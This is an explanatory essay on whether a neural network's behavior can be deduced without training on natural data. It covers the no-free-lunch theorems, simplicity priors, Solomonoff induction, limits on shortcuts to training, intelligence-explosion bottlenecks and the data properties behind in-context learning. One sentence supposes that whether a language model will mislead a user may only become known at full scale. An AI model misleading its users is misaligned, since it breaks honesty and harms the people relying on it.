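# How far the behavior of neural networks can be deduced without training on natural data

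## Why might the behavior of a neural network be impossible to deduce in advance?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, as a list of numbers and passes it through many layers of multiplication and simple nonlinear steps. The result is another list of numbers, which represents a label, an image or the next word. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. How much of a network's behavior could a person work out in advance from its design, without training it on text or images from the world?

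Language models, the networks behind chatbots, make a convenient example. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the next token really is "sat" and the model had given it a probability of 0.25. The loss, a measure of prediction error, is then −ln 0.25, about 1.39. With a probability of 0.9 it would have been about 0.11. Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the learning rule moves all the weights a little that way:

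θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (a list of slopes, one per weight), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this step over an enormous amount of text.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four ingredients that together determine the result of training: the architecture (the layout of the function), the data, the task (the training objective, such as low loss on next-token prediction), and the learning rule, including its starting weights and settings. Researchers can inspect all four and record every weight at every step. The paper attributes the difficulty of predicting the result to complexity, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly and data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

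A computer given all four ingredients will produce the trained network, so in one sense the result does follow from them, but this is just training. In this dispute, deduction has the narrower meaning of working out a result from the network's design, the learning rule and general principles, without samples of the data.

### Natural data and Zipf's law

Natural data are the text, images, sound and other records that people or the physical world produce, as opposed to examples generated to train a model. Any source of such data has a data distribution, which is how probable each possible example is. Researchers can't observe this distribution directly, so they collect a sample, called the dataset, and compute data statistics from it. These are numbers or curves, such as how often each word occurs.

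Zipf's law, named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, describes how often words occur in a long English text. If the words are ranked from most common to rarest, the word at rank r has a frequency of roughly C/r, where C is a constant. If "the", at rank 1, makes up 6% of the text, the word at rank 2 makes up about 3%, the word at rank 3 about 2%, and the word at rank 1,000 about 0.006%, or one word in 17,000. This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The power is called the exponent, and here it is 1, ignoring the minus sign.

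The exponent greatly affects how much text a model needs. With an exponent of 2, the most common word would make up about 61% of the text, and the word at rank 1,000 would appear about once in 1.6 million words. A model would therefore need about a hundred times as much training text to encounter that word equally often.

Someone who had never seen a text might have guessed the curve of word frequencies. The psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that typing at random, with the space bar among the keys, also produces "words" whose frequencies fall off roughly as a power law with an exponent near 1. But thinking about random typing would not reveal that "the" is the most common word in English, or which city's name tends to follow "the capital of France is". So it may be possible to deduce some facts about a dataset but not others.

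### The argument in four premises

The case against deduction runs as follows.

1. What a network learns depends on the data it trains on.
2. The relevant facts about natural data are contingent: they could have been otherwise, and neither logic nor the network's design settles them.
3. To know contingent facts of this kind, one has to sample the data.
4. Even with those facts in hand, their effect on the network shows only in training.

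Each premise is stronger than the one before, so people who accept the first may reject different later ones. Hardly anyone disputes that a network's behavior depends on its training data. If one network is trained on French and an identical one on Finnish, they will write different languages. The premise that the relevant facts are contingent is less secure. As the random typist shows, almost any process would produce some of the regularities found in English, so those regularities are hardly accidents of the language.

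Samples are needed because any given data support only so much inference, however clever the reasoner is and however much time they have. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an online essay, makes this argument with the example of discovering gravity from four images, which fails because the images don't carry enough information. In physics, a reasoner who tries simple equations first may well be able to reach relativity from very few observations, because the laws are short and there are not many simple equations to try. This approach helps much less with text, where a large part of what a model learns is a huge number of separate facts that can't be guessed from a short formula.

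The idea of predicting from "no samples" is also somewhat artificial. A researcher who predicts, without running experiments, that a language model will learn grammar is drawing on decades of earlier reading, which is itself a sample of natural text.

Most of the disagreement concerns the last premise. If it is false, a researcher could measure a few statistics and calculate the rest. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, so their concessions are useful evidence. They write that practitioners still train networks with methods that came largely from trial and error. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how loss falls as data, model size or computation grows. No existing framework can robustly predict their exponents from first principles in realistic settings, and researchers widely believe that structure in the dataset largely determines those exponents. This does not show that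 such predictions are impossible. Simon and colleagues expect a solution within a decade, and want a theory of data alongside the theory of learning.

### Four ways of finding out

Depending on which premises hold for a particular result, a researcher can get at it by one of four routes.

| Way | What the researcher works from | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The network's design, the learning rule and general principles, with no samples | The relevant facts about the data follow from general principles, and so does their effect on learning |
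| Measurement | Samples of the data and statistics from them, with no training | The facts need sampling, but a known formula turns them into a prediction |
| Small training run | A small, cheap network after training on the data | The effect shows only in training, but carries over to larger networks |
| Full training run | The finished network itself | Always, at full cost |

There is probably no single yes or no answer to whether a network's behavior can be deduced, because the same model can call for four different methods. We can deduce fairly safely that it will predict common words better than rare ones, since common words supply more examples to learn from. We can count how many examples the training text supplies of a given rare word. A small training run may show how fast the loss falls with more text. But perhaps nobody can tell whether the model will manage some particular kind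 of arithmetic, or whether it will mislead a user, until the full-sized network exists.

### Why AI research made this a live dispute

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts this and cites some recent figures. The AI company Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty", to AI assistance in developing code.

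Code is only one input to research, though. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how a company might run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. It adds that this would multiply only the thinking, because the researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data. If a full training run is the only way to learn how a new dataset affects a network, even a million researchers will have to wait for the same computers.

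People in the field mostly think that the behavior of neural networks has to be discovered by experiment. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews by the research organisation Forethought, most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where one participant saw no limit "other than maybe data", which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out to answer a sceptic who insists that machine learning is empirical and that nobody can do it a priori.

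The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, but the version in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a forum comment, still relies on past experiments. The comment builds on "research taste", the set of skills that determines how much a person learns from each experiment. It argues that the very best researchers may have ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, with nearly the same brains and experience, so much higher levels should be possible. With enough taste, it says, "you don't need to do experiments at all", though it immediately adds that such a researcher would infer everything from experiments that others have already done. Old experiments on natural data already contain samples and training runs, so the researcher would be learning more from past runs rather than deducing behavior without samples.

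Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for results that seemed to come from nowhere, has served as an example of insight without trial. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees no principled reason why AI could not surpass the best humans at insight and creativity, "like how Ramanujan or Einstein outshone graduate students with similar calculating ability". Svozil (2016), writing earlier on machine learning as a systematic method of induction, took Ramanujan as the typical representative of the alternative, discovery by intuition and ingenuity. Neither text claims that comparable insight into machine learning could replace training runs, and that stronger claim has no obvious source.

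A well-known story, retold in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, shows a limit of the comparison. Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. The condition reduces to x² = n(n+1)/2, and the solution in that range is n = 288 and x = 204. Ramanujan immediately answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. The question contained all the information he needed. To find the average number of houses on a street in Madras, however, he would have had to count them or ask someone who had.

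Nobody seems to have answered the Ramanujan passage in these terms. *You can't skip exploration* comes close. It claims that even "the best reasoner in the world", with everyone's general knowledge, would have to experiment to make new discoveries, because a sense of which experiments are worth running comes from experience in the particular field. It makes a partial exception for anyone who has a perfect simulation of the domain. Replies that rest on data in particular come from people who train models for a living.

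### Is the dataset all that counts?

James Betker, then almost a year into a job at OpenAI, made the strongest early statement that a model's behavior comes from its dataset. In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), Betker reported noticing, after a great many training runs, how similar the results were. Image generators produced the same images even when their architectures were quite different, or when some built an image piece by piece and others started from noise and removed it step by step. Betker concluded that models trained on the same dataset, with enough weights and training time, "converge to the same point", and that their behavior comes from "your dataset, nothing else". In this view, architecture and all other factors only make the use of computation more efficient.

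This is a practitioner's impression, not backed by measurements. Two years later, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar argument from the history of language models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, which the post attributes almost entirely to larger and better-targeted datasets. The post calls its own evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing the claim by training models on every combination of old and new recipes with old and new data, using the same amount of computation, to see where the gains come from.

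*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a test of that kind. It combined public model recipes from each year between 2019 (GPT-2) and 2025 (OLMo-2) with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations from scratch. The models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, meaning that a model trained on the 2025 text could reach a given score with about a twelfth of the computation. Six years of better recipes raised efficiency 3.7-fold.

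The gain from data was about three times the gain from architecture, but a 3.7-fold gain from architecture is too large to count as "nothing else". Betker would presumably class it as efficiency. It is also doubtful how far the ratio holds for large models. The post suggests that small networks gain more from careful selection of text because they have little capacity to waste, and that newer architectures were valuable mainly because they let very large training runs finish without breaking down. Its combined gain is 1.57-fold a year, whereas Anson Ho and colleagues estimate about 3-fold a year for the field as a whole, so a good part of the progress could not be measured in these runs.

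*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the last decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. Small experiments underestimate the benefit of such innovations. The study may in turn underestimate the benefit of better data, because it measures efficiency by loss, and better data may improve what a model can do more than it improves the loss. How much data and architecture each contribute at the largest scale is still unknown.

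For deduction, how well the effects of recipe and text collection add up in the crossed experiment matters more than the headline ratio. Adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each text collection accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across the seven-by-seven grid, using 13 numbers to describe 49 cells. If this additivity held at scale, researchers could test a new dataset once, with any convenient recipe, and skip most of the combinations, though they would still have to train a model. The post also relays a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could simply try by running ablations, which are experiments that change one ingredient and train again.

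It may be hard to tell which data is better without training on it, because the answer depends on the test. The Pile, a collection from 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse in these runs than the older OpenWebText, which holds only web pages with enough votes on Reddit. This is probably because the benchmark questions are written in ordinary English prose. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a coding benchmark.

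If a big enough model converges to its dataset, as Betker claims, then in principle one could deduce its behavior from the dataset without ever training it. That would support the first premise of the argument and refute the last. In practice, the dataset contains too few examples for this to work. The GPT-2 vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five. A thousand trillion tokens of text could contain at most one in 300 million of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many sensible sentences are missing too, and a dataset alone doesn't determine how a model should continue a sentence that never occurs in it.

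When several patterns fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that comes from its architecture and learning rule. Simon and colleagues report evidence that large models of different designs tend to learn similar internal representations, though researchers have not agreed on how to measure the similarity. If the finding holds, Betker's generators probably gave similar results because they share a bias that happens to suit photographs. Generators with other biases would fit the same training images but generate something else, and according to the no-free-lunch theorems, no bias is better than another on average over all possible problems.

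## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove, and what do they leave open?

The no-free-lunch theorems formalize the claim that nobody can tell which inductive bias is best without knowing something about the world. In these theorems, a learner is any rule that takes labeled examples and returns a prediction for every possible input. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learners by their error on inputs outside the training set, because a learner can get the training examples right by memorizing them. Wolpert proved that all learners have the same average error on unseen inputs if every possible way of labeling the inputs counts equally.

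Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version for two labels that amounts to this:

E_f [error of A(S) on inputs outside S] = 1/2

Here f is the true labeling, S is the training sample, and A(S) is the predictor that learner A produces from S. E_f averages over all possible labelings with equal weight. A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, and the equality can fail under other scoring rules. With ten possible labels, the average error is 9/10, again the same as random guessing. Wolpert's full theorem also covers cases where the same input can have different labels on different occasions.

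Some consequences sound absurd. Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners, holds back part of the data and keeps the learner that predicts that part best. On Wolpert's average, it does exactly as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the learner that predicts that part worst.

### A case with eight inputs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or nasty. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found them all nasty. There are four ways to label the other two. The table gives the error of two predictors for each labeling.

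| True labels of the two untried kinds | Error of predicting "nasty, nasty" | Error of predicting "nasty, tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| nasty, nasty | 0 | 1/2 |
| nasty, tasty | 1/2 | 0 |
| tasty, nasty | 1/2 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any other predictor would have the same four errors in a different order, because it would get both labels right in one of the four rows, one label right in two rows, and neither right in the remaining row.

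The argument doesn't depend on the first six bowls being nasty. Those bowls could be labeled in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and each leaves four ways to label the other two, which accounts for all 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings. Since the average error is 1/2 within every group of four, it is 1/2 overall. The same argument works for any number of inputs, as long as at least one remains unseen.

### The uniform average

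Counting all labelings equally amounts to assuming that a separate fair coin toss decides each label. The labels already seen then give no information about the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under this assumption, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Critics pointed out this problem almost at once. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who called the uniform distribution the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

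Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one learner must first justify a non-uniform distribution over possible worlds, and that just as many of these distributions favor the rival learner. He never claimed that all learners do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needed to justify the uniform distribution just as much, and never did. They seem to have the better case here. But their criticism doesn't affect a weaker point Wolpert made in 1992, that nobody can rule out a patternless universe a priori, so a priori reasoning alone can't establish how to generalize.

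A weaker theorem needs no averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some world in which it does badly and another learner does well. In one such world, each unseen input has the opposite of the label that the first learner predicts. A second learner that returns this world's labeling whatever the data will make no mistakes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. Learning theory can guarantee that, given enough data, the method will do nearly as well as the best rule in the set. This is a good reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite. The guarantee doesn't help if every rule in the set is bad, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no model has an absolute justification. Someone who wants to deduce what a network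 will learn from photographs therefore still needs a reason to think that the network's bias suits photographs.

### Simple data and simple networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose such a reason: real data are simple, and neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A short program can print a million 1s, but the result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits, which for 100 bits is fewer than one string in 10²⁹. Almost all the datasets in a uniform average are therefore patternless.

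To show that real labels are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress them. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and writing out their labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. A network that assigns high probabilities to the right labels makes a shorter code possible. At a loss of 0.3, for example, the labels would take about 22,000 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network. The total is shorter than the direct code if the network compresses to less than about 18 kilobytes. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

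To study the networks' part in the match between networks and data, researchers rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still generalized. They also found that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas. Untrained language models with random weights had a similar preference.

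Untrained models' preference for simplicity comes from their design, so researchers can discover it without natural data. But Goldblum and colleagues established the simplicity of real data empirically, by compressing datasets. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the possibility that the world is not especially simple, and that datasets are simple because of how people classify things and collect and assemble examples. In that case, the success of the models' preference would depend on facts about people, which look even harder to deduce than facts about nature.

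The word "simple" is also imprecise. A pattern that a short program can describe in one programming language may need a long program in another, so choosing the language is part of choosing the bias. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still considered it an open question whether networks minimize any precise kind of complexity. The candidates included program length, circuit size and the size of the weights.

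Even a known preference for simplicity wouldn't determine what a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as a search for the shortest total description, which is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections for its errors. Suppose a crude rule takes 50 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a better rule takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.1. The crude rule gives the shorter total description up to about 12,400 examples, and the better rule does after that. To predict the switch, a researcher would need to know how well each rule fits the data.

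Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, turns the same preference into a guarantee. Wilson argues that a learner needs no hard limits on what it can represent, only a "soft" bias that favors simple solutions among those that fit. For a predictor h that compresses to K bits, after training on n independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

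error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error on new data of a predictor that compresses to one kilobyte exceeds its training error by at most 24 percentage points. A network that had memorized 50,000 random ten-way labels would need about 166,000 bits, so the square root in the bound would exceed 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Wilson cites a tighter 2022 calculation by Lotfi and colleagues that bounded the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%.

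Wilson's reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that a bias for simplicity suits so many kinds of natural data that one architecture, the transformer, has replaced specialized designs for text, images and tables. This is a persuasive explanation of why learning works, but it can't predict what a particular network will do before it is trained, because computing the generalization bound requires training the network, measuring its training error and compressing its file.

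### Solomonoff's prior and its error bound

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described what may be the most general bias for simplicity. A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing data, and Solomonoff's covers every pattern a computer could generate. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The prior probability of a sequence x is the total for all programs whose output begins with x:

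M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the values of M for each possible continuation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives Solomonoff's bound on the error of these predictions:

Σ_t E[(M_t − μ_t)²] < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

Here μ is the true distribution, and M_t and μ_t are the probabilities that the learner and the true distribution give to the symbol at step t. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and O(1) is a constant. The sum covers infinitely many predictions but has a finite upper bound, so the learner's probabilities must approach the true ones. The bound grows in proportion to K(μ).

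If a source repeats the same block of 1,000 coin tosses forever, the shortest program for it has to contain the block, so it is about 1,000 bits long. During the first pass, every learner gets about 500 tosses wrong on average, and Solomonoff's prior is no help. The prior helps a lot once the repetition starts, because a learner that looks for short programs will soon stop making mistakes, while one that treats each toss as new will be wrong half the time forever. So a good general prior can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but it can't supply the 1,000 toss results that pick out this source from the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sources of this kind.

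Solomonoff's result has its own limits. No computer can calculate M exactly, and the choice of programming language adds a constant that can outweigh everything else when there is little data. Lattimore and Hutter also note that the bound limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. In their example, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the eight numbers beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. If it saw a random half of the inputs instead, it would very likely find the true rule.

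*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that learning requires a bias, and ultimately a bias about biases, that neither experience nor evolution could have taught. The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore as much of a problem for relying on data alone as for relying on deduction alone.

### How much could a superior mind infer from a falling apple?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the best-known claim that people greatly underestimate how much can be inferred from small samples. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The story's humans, whose average IQ is 140, spend decades studying a few grids of about four million bits each and eventually work out the physics of the universe that sent them. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "under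 direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Even within this limit, a law that takes 1,000 bits to specify could in principle be identified from only 1,000 bits of evidence, and a single uncompressed webcam frame contains millions of bits.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply by a computational physicist, objects that most of those bits are redundant or irrelevant. Once a few frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next thousand add almost nothing. The attraction between two apples half a meter apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Two apples falling side by side with no visible pull between them look like evidence against Newton's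 law. The physicist illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

Commenters defended Yudkowsky by arguing that relativity, written as an equation, may be about as simple as Newton's theory, so a mind that ranks theories by simplicity would keep both. The physicist had read the passage as saying that the frames would make relativity fairly probable. If the claim is only that relativity would be on the list, it is plausible, but the frames contribute little, since a mathematician could list short equations without seeing them. Nobody in the dispute suggests that three frames would reveal who dropped the apple.

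*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives a simpler example of missing information. If someone has three siblings, and the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence can determine the sex of the third from that. The essay also compares a mind born with the right inductive bias to a randomly initialized network that, by extreme luck, starts with the weights of a fully trained one. Such a network would need no training, but only because its initial weights already contained the knowledge.

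### The limit of computation

A prediction can also fail when the data are sufficient, because working it out takes too long. The same essay uses the example of the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. A map provides all the data needed, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe. Better methods rule out most routes without trying them, and by 2006 researchers had used them to solve a case from chip design with 85,900 points exactly, so the essay is wrong to conclude that the problem is out of reach for a couple of hundred cities.

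An observer with limited computing power can learn something by running a program, even a known one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure such an observer can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can create information in this sense. So a researcher who had a network's complete design and its entire dataset might still learn something by training it.

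Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a theorem that bears on whether there is a shortcut to the outcome of training. They also presented it that year under the title *On the universality of deep learning*. The theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights after one example at a time. It covers any learning task that some algorithm can solve efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For each such task, Abbe and Sandon construct a network of manageable size, with specially chosen starting weights, that learns the task about as well because its training imitates the algorithm.

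Abbe and Sandon's theorem is about what training can learn, but combined with the time hierarchy theorem, a basic result of computer science from 1965, it also suggests a limit on shortcuts. Suppose a method could take a short description of any network and its data and work out the result of training with far less computation than training takes. Applied to Abbe and Sandon's networks, which can imitate other efficient algorithms, it would also give the results of those algorithms with far less computation than running them. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out for some computations. So there is probably no such shortcut that works for every network, although moderate speedups may still be possible because the imitation itself takes extra steps.

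These results don't apply to typical networks. Abbe and Sandon choose starting weights that build a kind of computer into the network, whereas ordinary training begins from random weights. A shortcut could fail on their networks and still work on every language model anyone has trained, much as people can solve large practical routing problems despite the difficulty of the hardest ones. Natural datasets also share regularities that may make their effects on a network easier to calculate.

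Abbe and Sandon deduce the outcome of some training runs. In a parity task, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of n binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. If each training step averages over all possible inputs and adds a little noise, the useful signals nearly cancel. For large n, a network of manageable size will then do hardly better than guessing, even after almost 2^(n/10) steps. This can be deduced without training the network or collecting data because the task's definition specifies everything relevant about its distribution.

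## Which features of text teach a model to learn from its prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, give the prompt "dog anjing, cat kucing, lion singa, elephant", which a good model continues with "gajah", the Indonesian word for elephant. Training text probably contains few lists like this, and the model is trained only to predict the next token. To explain this ability, researchers had to find out which properties of text matter, because ordinary text has no complete definition like that of a parity task.

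The alternative is in-weights learning, in which the model stores an association in its weights over many training steps. A model that completes "the capital of France is" from memory uses in-weights learning. If the prompt introduces an invented country and its capital, the model can name that capital only through in-context learning.

### The induction head

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores each earlier token by its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the tokens' information in those proportions.

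An induction head completes a repeated pair. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, it raises the probability of B. Take the text "Vorn Pelk sat down. Vorn", with an invented name and each word as one token. The mechanism, as Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, describes it, has four steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at "Pelk" attends to the token just before it, "Vorn".
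2. That head copies "Vorn" into a spare part of the list of numbers that represents "Pelk". This list now records both the token and its predecessor.
3. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Vorn" looks for a position whose recorded predecessor is "Vorn", and finds "Pelk".
4. It copies "Pelk" forward, which makes "Pelk" the likely next token.

The name need not have appeared in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that induction heads also play a major role in in-context learning beyond literal copying, in both small and large models. This is still in dispute, since a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt attributes learning from worked examples to a different set of heads.

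### Bursts, rare classes and changing labels

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) began research into the role of training data with artificial sequences of pictures, because researchers can control every property of such sequences. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight pairs of image and label followed by one more image, whose label the transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the labels or look for a match in the sequence.

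Two tests showed whether the model had learned to use the context or had memorized the characters' labels. In one, the sequence contained two new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could work out the right label only from the context. In the other, the final character was familiar from training but did not occur earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on memory. The researchers then varied the training data one property at a time.

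- **Burstiness** is the tendency of an item to occur in clusters, as "lava" does in an article about volcanoes. In a bursty sequence, the final character had already appeared three times. More bursty sequences meant more in-context learning and less memorizing.
- **Rare classes** had the same effect. In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images. Without bursts, though, many classes were not enough.
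- **Changing meanings** helped too. Some characters had several possible labels but kept one label within a sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a conversation.

More varied drawings of each character also increased in-context learning, which surprised the researchers. The variation made both in-context learning and memorizing harder, but it had a larger effect on memorizing.

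In all these runs, the network learned from context at the expense of memorizing, or the reverse. Large language models do both, and Stephanie Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making the character frequencies follow a power law. With an exponent of 0, meaning equal frequencies, the network relied on context alone. With an exponent of 1, it memorized the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. With larger exponents, in-context learning declined, and at 3 the three most common characters made up 97% of the data. Word frequencies in English have an exponent of about 1, but the researchers warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

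They also trained two older kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. These networks had the same depth and number of weights as the transformer and were trained on the same data, but they never did better than chance on the in-context test. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba can learn in context, so this failure doesn't extend to all recurrent networks. The result is still a clear counterexample to Betker's "nothing else", because the architecture determined whether the ability appeared when the dataset was held fixed.

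### A two-number model of the mechanism

Reddy reproduced these effects with random vectors in place of images and a network of only two attention layers plus a classifier. An even simpler model kept the classifier but replaced the attention layers with two adjustable numbers, and it still responded to the data in the same ways. One number, a, sets how strongly each token attends to its predecessor. The other, b, sets how strongly the final item attends to a match. In a simplified version of the mathematics, with N pairs in the sequence, the share of attention on the correct label is

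share = e^y / (e^y + 2N), where y = b · e^a / (e^a + N)

With N = 8, the share is 6% when a = 5 and b = 0, which is no better than spreading attention evenly. It is 16% when a = 0 and b = 10, and 99.9% when a = 5 and b = 10. Neither number raises the share much without the other, which helps to explain why the ability appears suddenly after a long period of little progress.

Before the jump, the network learns to guess among the labels present in the sequence, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. According to Reddy's analysis, this progress leads the network towards the full mechanism. If every sequence contained all the possible labels, this guessing would not improve accuracy, and learning should become unreliable. Reddy confirmed this prediction in the full network. This is a success for theory, though on data whose distribution Reddy had specified.

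### Why the ability can fade

Stephanie Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). In-context learning peaked and then disappeared as the network came to rely on memory, while the training loss kept falling. Extrapolating from the shorter runs would not have predicted this. An exponent of 1 delayed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Reddy saw no decline in the smaller network and suggests that larger ones may slowly memorize a finite training set.

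Bryan Chan (not Stephanie Chan), Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain both the rise and the decline of in-context learning. Their theoretical model combines a predictor that memorizes with one that copies labels from the context, and it learns to use whichever has the lower error on each input. The memorizing predictor improves with every example of an item. The copying predictor works on items it has never seen, but irrelevant labels in the context keep its loss from falling below a certain level.

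Suppose there are ten possible labels and an item always has the same one. After n examples, a standard estimator that the theory uses gives that label a probability of (n + 0.5)/(n + 5). The loss from predicting by memory is then 1.39 after one example, 0.36 after ten and 0.04 after a hundred. In one of the paper's settings, where one of the eight labels in the context is irrelevant, the copying predictor's loss cannot fall below about 0.028. Memory therefore has the lower loss by the 160th example at the latest. A common item reaches that point early in training and a rare one much later, so a long tail of rare items keeps in-context learning useful for longer.

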